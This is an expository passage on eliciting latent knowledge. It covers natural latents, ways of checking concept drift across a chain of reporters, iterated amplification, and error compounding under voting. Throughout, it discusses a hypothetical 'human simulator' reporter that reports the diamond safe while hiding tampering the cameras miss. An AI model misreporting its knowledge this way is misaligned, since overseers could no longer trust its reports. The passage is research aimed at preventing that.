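Some concepts should be easier to carry over because any model that explains the same observations has to contain them. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, state conditions that guarantee this. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observable parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

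- Mediation: once $\Lambda$ is known, $X_1$ gives no further information about $X_2$.
- Redundancy: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas in equilibrium is approximately a natural latent. It can be estimated from either of two well-separated regions, and given the temperature, the detailed state of one region provides almost no further information about the other.

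If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it is a function of any variable of Bob's that satisfies mediation. Mediation means that everything $X_1$ and $X_2$ share goes through Bob's variable. Alice's variable can be worked out from either $X_1$ or $X_2$ alone, so it is part of what they share, and Bob's variable must contain it. The conditions are also necessary for this guarantee. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his hidden variable, since it trivially satisfies mediation, so the guarantee requires Alice's variable to be a function of $X_1$ and, by the same argument, of $X_2$.

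Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use this to check whether their concepts will survive a change of theory, as Newtonian gravity survives within general relativity. In a chain, $M_1$ is the old theory and each later predictor is a new one. A concept that is a natural latent in $M_1$ would be a function of the right variables in every later predictor, even if people couldn't recognise those variables. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find this function or that the function is simple.

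#### How much error the guarantee allows

The conditions hold only approximately in most interesting cases. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ measure how far Bob's variable is from satisfying mediation, and $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ how far Alice's is from satisfying redundancy, both in bits. The uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once Bob's is known is then

$$H(\Lambda_A \mid \Lambda_B) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

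Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, and flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always has the same majority, so knowing it leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority. Since the flips are independent given the bias, $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero, and knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority. With only two possible answers, the best guess is therefore wrong at most 6% of the time.

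Over several steps, the result depends on which concepts the builder compares. If each predictor's version of the concept leaves up to 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the previous version, these amounts can add up:

$$H(\Lambda_1 \mid \Lambda_N) \le \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} H(\Lambda_k \mid \Lambda_{k+1}).$$

A yes/no concept contains at most one bit, so after nine steps this sum guarantees nothing. But if all the predictors agree on the observables, the builder can apply the theorem directly to $M_1$ and $M_N$, and the bound doesn't grow with the number of steps. So for a natural latent, it's better to compare each translation with the original concept than only with the previous version.

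#### Where the guarantee runs out

A small average error can hide every case that matters. Suppose tampering removes the diamond in one case in 1,000, but the cameras still show a diamond. The camera footage then leaves only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. "The diamond is in the room" is therefore very nearly redundant across the cameras, and translating it as "the cameras show a diamond" easily stays within the allowed error. The redundancy condition requires the observables to reveal the concept, whereas ELK is about facts they don't reveal.

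Successive predictors also don't agree exactly on the observables, since each one is supposed to forecast better than the last. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* identifies this as a weakness of the guarantee, because two models can give almost identical forecasts and still have natural latents that don't translate into each other. For example, one model might assign a probability of only $2^{-50}$ to a second, very different account of the world. This would barely change its forecasts, but evidence as surprising as 50 correctly predicted coin flips could make the second account the leading one. A new mode of prediction has a similar structure in its early stage.

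A reader commenting on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubts that two agents trained on somewhat different data would differ in this way. It may also be right for a small amount of decisive evidence to change someone's concepts, as when one experiment settles a dispute between two theories. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* partly addresses the problem. If a concept remains a natural latent when the weights of the different accounts change, it is approximately natural in each account. A builder could therefore vary the weight of a new mode and check which concepts remain natural latents.

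### Checks for drift

One check is to translate a state into the new predictor's terms and back. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposes, for small models, choosing a pair of maps that lets each model simulate the other. In the paper's example, an agent wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four positions, then learns that there are five. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between.

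The best maps found in ten searches matched the ends correctly, so the goal carried over. Mapping positions from the old model to the new one and back returned each end position to itself almost every time, and each of the two middle positions about 85% of the time. In the opposite round trip, the new model's central position came back as itself only 28% of the time, because the old model has no central position.

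That low figure is a false alarm, since the goal was preserved. A perfect round trip can be just as misleading. If one map turns "the diamond is in the room" into "the camera shows a diamond" and the other turns it back, every answer returns unchanged. The round trip measures whether information is preserved, so it doesn't detect two mistakes in meaning that cancel out.

A builder can also compare reporters that are far apart in the chain. In the chair example, neighbouring reporters disagree on at most two of the four cases, while $R_1$ and $R_4$ disagree on all four. Comparing distant reporters can therefore reveal drift that comparing neighbours misses, although it also flags the harmless change about the new leg. The builder could also compare the chain with a new reporter trained for $M_N$ in one jump, but the result is harder to interpret. The jump may produce a human simulator, so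 disagreement about possible tampering could mean that the chain has worked, and agreement could mean that it has failed. Comparing two chains with different intermediate predictors avoids this problem, but it can't reveal a bias that both chains share.

The builder can also go back and test each reporter on cases that people can label. This would catch a reporter that had lost the ordinary meaning of "chair", but not one whose answers had changed only in cases without labels. The test becomes much more useful if people stage cases where the candidate meanings imply different answers. For example, they could secretly replace a chair piece by piece and ask each reporter whether anything had happened to the chair. This works only for changes that people think of and can carry out.

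The labellers' own concepts may drift too. People who have worked with the reporters for years may start to use the phrase "the same chair" the way the reporters do, and their new labels would then confirm the changed meaning. Keeping the original labels, with written reasons for them, would make such a change easier to notice. But the original labels can't settle new kinds of cases, so people would still have to decide whether they had refined the concept or picked up a new meaning from the reporters.

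## Comparison with iterated amplification and distillation

Iterated amplification and distillation is an older proposal that also builds a trusted system in small steps. A person answers a hard question with help from several copies of a model, and the model then learns to give the same answer unaided. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions, and the cycle repeats. The argument for it is inductive, as it is for a chain of reporters. If the first stage is trustworthy and every step preserves that trustworthiness, the last stage is trustworthy too.

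### One cycle, step by step

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks too large for one person to do or even judge. One of its examples is choosing between two designs for a city's transport system. The person could ask one copy of the model to compare the costs, another to work out which passengers each design serves badly, and a third to look for risks. The person then weighs the answers, which takes value judgements as well as facts, and the model is supposed to learn both.

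```
X = an untrained model
repeat:
    draw a question Q
    for i = 1 to k:
        Q[i] = the person's next subquestion
        A[i] = X(Q[i])
    A = the person's answer to Q, given A[1], ..., A[k]
    train X to answer Q with A
```

The inner loop and the line after it are the amplification, because the person and the copies together can do more than one copy alone. The last line is the distillation, which trains a single fast model to reproduce the result of that slower process.

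One of the 2018 tasks makes a good worked question. Take a card shuffle that always moves the cards in the same way, and suppose it moves a card from position 1 to 4, from 4 to 2, then to 7, 3, 8, 5, 6 and back to 1. Where is the card from position 1 after five shuffles? The person can look up the effect of one shuffle and leaves the rest to the model:

1. Where does a card in position 1 go after two shuffles? The model answers 2.
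2. Where does a card in position 2 go after two shuffles? The model answers 3.
3. Where does a card in position 3 go after one shuffle? The person looks it up and finds 8.

The answer is 8, and the model trains on it. Once the model can handle four to seven shuffles, the person can use the same method for eight to fifteen, so each round of learning doubles the range.

At first the model answers at random, so it learns only what the person can work out alone. Later, each of its answers stands in for a tree of earlier work. With ten subquestions per question, five levels of splitting would produce 100,000 questions at the lowest level, but the person never asks more than ten at a time.

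### What the 2018 experiments showed

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tried the method on five artificial tasks, including the repeated shuffle and finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A short program split the questions in place of a person. OpenAI, where the team worked, said that involving a real person would have introduced complications, so it left that for later. To call the program less often, the researchers trained a second model to imitate how it split and combined questions, and used that model to produce the training data.

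The main model learned the tasks almost as fast as a model trained directly on correct answers, but used about twice the computation per question. Because splitting a question is much easier to learn than answering it, amplification needed only 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program, depending on the task, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for direct training.

This was worth knowing in 2018 because the process could easily have been unstable, since the training target kept moving and nobody supplied correct answers to the full questions. But every task came with a known way to split it up. The researchers say the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can split up real problems.

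### Two inductions compared

| | Amplification and distillation | Chain of reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted starting point | A person's own answers | An honest translation for a weak predictor |
| What each step must preserve | The model answers as the person would with more time and help | The reporter's answers track the same facts |
| Source of added capability | More copies of the model working on parts of the question | Ordinary training on observations |
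| Where people take part | In every cycle, splitting questions and combining answers | Labelling easy cases and checking the first reporter |

Most of the differences follow from the source of the added capability. In amplification, everything the model learns has passed through questions and answers that a person could read, so its knowledge is already in human concepts and needs no translation. In the chain, the stronger predictor learns whatever helps it forecast the footage, whether or not it is in human concepts, and only the reporter carries over from the previous predictor.

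Amplification needs the person to add something in every cycle, though the improvement can be small. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, their output is still a useful training target. But if people reach a kind of problem that they can't usefully split, the model stops improving on those problems. A chain doesn't have this limit, since its predictors would get better without any people involved, but the reporter may fail to keep up with them.

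In distillation, however, the model has to match the person's answers but doesn't have to follow the person's steps, so in the shuffle task it might find a quite different shortcut. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei count this as an advantage, because solving a problem piece by piece can be much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But a model that finds its own methods may also form its own concepts. The person supervising it then has to find out what it knows, which was the original problem, so amplification may need an honest reporter inside its own loop.

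### How each scheme handles errors

Splitting a question into parts compounds errors. Suppose the person combines ten answers, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong answer spoils the result. The result is then wrong about 10% of the time. If the next model has that error rate and the person combines ten of its answers in the same way, the result is wrong about 63% of the time. The 2018 experiments showed a mild version of this effect, in which the amplified system was slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than the model alone was at the level below.

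Reliability amplification is the attempt to push the error rate back down by combining several fallible answers to the same question. The simplest method is a majority vote. If each answer is wrong with probability $p$ and the errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong when exactly two or all three are wrong:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

With $p = 0.1$ this is $0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028$, so three answers that are each wrong 10% of the time give a vote that is wrong 2.8% of the time.

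In the example with ten subquestions, taking three votes on each one cuts its error rate from 1% to 0.03%, and the combined answer is wrong only 0.3% of the time. The error rate now falls from one cycle to the next. This works only if the model's initial error rate is below about 3.5% per answer. Above that, splitting the question into ten adds more error than voting removes.

Real questions often have many acceptable answers, which makes voting harder. If 99 answers out of 100 are good but all different, the copies can't outvote the bad one unless they can recognise good answers other than their own. In one proposal, three copies discuss the question, each suggest an answer, and vote on which suggestions they approve of. The discussion and voting take time the copies could have spent working on the question. The proposal also relies on the copies being about equally capable, since a bad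 copy much smarter than the other two could probably persuade them to approve a bad answer.

#### Errors that every copy inherits

Voting fails outright when the errors aren't independent. Three copies of the same model have the same weights and training data, so a question that fools one will often fool the others. The outcome depends on how often the model is wrong on the particular question, whatever its average over all questions:

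| Chance that one answer to this question is wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of nine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.09% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Voting greatly helps a model that has a 10% chance of error on every question, but it doesn't help a model with the same average accuracy that always gets the same 10% of questions wrong.

Inherited errors are also the main concern in a chain. A builder could train several reporters at each step from different random starting points and keep the ones whose answers agree. The Alignment Research Center considered this for a single predictor and concluded that it helps only if some of the reporters are already direct translators. If training tends to produce human simulators, their answers will agree and the builder will keep them. Reporters that all started as edits of the same $R_k$ would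 also share $R_k$'s errors.

One advantage of amplification is that the person produces new training answers in every cycle, so a chance mistake in an early model tends to disappear when a later cycle revisits the question. The person can also check some answers against known facts. In the network task, when the model named a first point on the shortest path that wasn't connected to the starting point, the program answered "?" instead of building on the mistake. In a chain, a wrong translation stays until a label contradicts it, and no label can do that for tampering that people can't recognise.

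Neither scheme corrects a mistake in the person's own judgement. People have looked for ways to split questions so finely that each copy sees only abstract pieces of a misleading argument. It remains unclear whether anyone can reason well under such restrictions.

### Why amplification leaves the translation problem open

In the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues generously assume that amplification and similar methods all work, and produce AI assistants that do science for people and honestly report what they find. "Science" here means every way people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. With such assistants, a person could run the SmartVault using far better knowledge than any human has today, stage much subtler tampering, and label it correctly.

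Their objection is that gradient descent and science may need different amounts of computation to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent changes a predictor's weights in whatever way improves its forecasts, while science changes people's beliefs in ways that people can follow. Training a successor to AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take much less computation than training one that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* gives a simpler case, a world with machine learning but without Newtonian mechanics. A network trained on a few hundred days of observations might predict the planets' positions accurately without anyone there learning about gravity.

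With the small amount of extra computation ARC allows, the assistants may therefore lack some of the predictor's knowledge. Suppose a plan corrupts the camera's memory through a transistor effect that no person or assistant has discovered. A reporter that simulates the best-informed human possible within that computation limit would match every training label and still report that the diamond is safe.

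ARC then considers letting people skip science and adopt whatever model of the world gradient descent finds. This approach, called imitative generalisation, searches for the change to people's beliefs that would most improve their predictions. In the worst case, the best model doesn't include the concepts of diamonds or robbers, so people who adopted it could forecast the footage but couldn't say what had happened in the room. Someone would still have to solve ontology identification by matching the model to human concepts.

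#### The best reply

Understanding an existing model may be much quicker than discovering it. Christiano and colleagues make this reply to their own argument, using a thought experiment in which aliens give us the program that simulates our universe. Working out its rules from scratch might have taken people tens of thousands of years. With the running code in front of them, they might find the part that corresponds to tables and chairs within a few years, and the right match could be obvious once they saw it.

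The planets example supports this reply. Someone with the trained network could test a proposed law of gravity against as many of its forecasts as they liked, and a good law would stand out because it is short and fits all of them. It's less clear that the right translation of a messy predictor would stand out as clearly. ARC accepts that people might recognise a correct translation, but wants a description of how they would do it for any model they might receive. Without one, a search for translations that look right could return a human simulator, because its answers also look right.

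A second reply is that if the labels come from people whose AI assistants helped train better assistants, which helped train still better ones, the bad reporter has to simulate the end result of that whole process. This might be slower or more complex than translating honestly, or the simulated answers might simply be correct. The Alignment Research Center allows for this possibility but says that relying on it would require a new argument.

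The argument about overhead mostly favors the chain. It supports letting predictors learn by ordinary training and limiting the overhead to translation, which the chain does, but it doesn't make the translation easier.

### Could amplified people check each step of the chain?

The two schemes could also work together, with an amplified person checking each new reporter before the builder continues. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI (2020)* describes a similar check in a version of amplification where a person assisted by a model inspects that same model whenever it changes.

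Small steps should make this inspection easier. The inspectors would compare two neighbouring predictors and two neighbouring reporters, and could split the work into questions such as which of the old variables have changed, what the new ones respond to, and whether the reporter reads them. They could also use $R_k$ for facts about the vault that they can't see. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of replacing the translator with a simulator, and each inspection independently catches 90% of such failures. Over 20 steps, inspection would reduce the chance of an unnoticed failure from 18% to 2%.

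The earlier argument about computation applies here too, though. If explaining a predictor's knowledge takes ten times as much computation as training it, explaining it in 20 instalments still does. Inspection is practical only if people can check that a translation still works without understanding everything the new predictor has learned. That seems plausible when most of the translation carries over, but much less so when the predictor adds a new mode of prediction, because inspectors then have to make sense of the whole mode in one step.

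*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety (2026)* describes an experiment in which delegating subtasks helped people with factual questions and reading comprehension but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks showed what a conversation was about, but no one had to judge whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. Inspecting a reporter could fail in the same way, because each variable might look harmless by itself while the evidence of simulation lies in how the reporter uses them together.

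In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a third induction, in which each generation of AI agents does the safety research for the next, slightly more capable one. They doubt that amplification, debate and similar methods can provide the supervision this needs. Some subtasks would still require difficult judgements on which experts would disagree, such as how much one can infer about a new model from a given experiment. Splitting a task helps as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the original, but it is not known whether that holds for this kind of research.

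Their other reason is that existing methods have no good way to combine uncertain pieces of evidence that depend on one another. They imagine ten research papers that all support the safety of the next model and all rest on one assumption about how such models behave. If the assumption has a 5% chance of being false, the ten papers can't bring the overall risk much below 5%, however convincing each is. The same would apply to ten inspections by copies of one assistant. Bowkis and colleagues add that such dependence can appear suddenly, because a new capability in the next model can undermine many results at once. Similarly, a new mode of prediction could defeat every check designed for the old one.

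### A sequence of delegates

Some of the chain's problems also arise when people change without any AI involved. Christiano and colleagues start from this fact in an appendix to the ELK report, where they suggest a use for an honest reporter. People today can judge whether the next 24 hours would go well for them, but not the distant consequences of an AI's plans. So a person uses the reporter to compare possible versions of herself tomorrow and picks the one she would most trust to decide on her behalf. That version picks the next, and so on, until the last, a much wiser delegate, judges the AI's plan.

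Small mistakes by each delegate can add up to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues regard this risk as reasonable and more or less unavoidable. They argue that everyone already makes daily choices that affect who they will be tomorrow, and that any hope of eventually reaching good conclusions depends on the same "bucket brigade". With or without an AI, people can at least reduce the risk by moving slowly and avoiding strange influences.

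Their example of a bad sequence starts with a ten-second advertisement by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to make paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides to devote her life to making them, and nobody looking back can find a day when anything went wrong. The proposed safeguard is to compare her with versions of herself who happened to see other advertisements. If nearly all of them think her plan is bad, her conclusion probably came from the advertisement.

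The comparison fails if most of the alternatives are bad. For example, people do well only in air close to what they evolved to breathe. If most other mixtures slowly drove them mad, most possible versions of them would share a mad conclusion. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to give extra weight to conditions close to those people are adapted to. A builder comparing reporters from several chains would need a similar rule, because most of the chains might have drifted in the same direction.

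The delegates can't support the chain directly, since each of them relies on a reporter that is already honest, but they do offer a fairer standard of comparison. Where people's values are still developing, it would be unreasonable to expect a chain of reporters to carry today's concepts forward unchanged, because people don't do so themselves. This doesn't apply to the question of whether a thief has taken the diamond, because the answer doesn't depend on how the owner changes.
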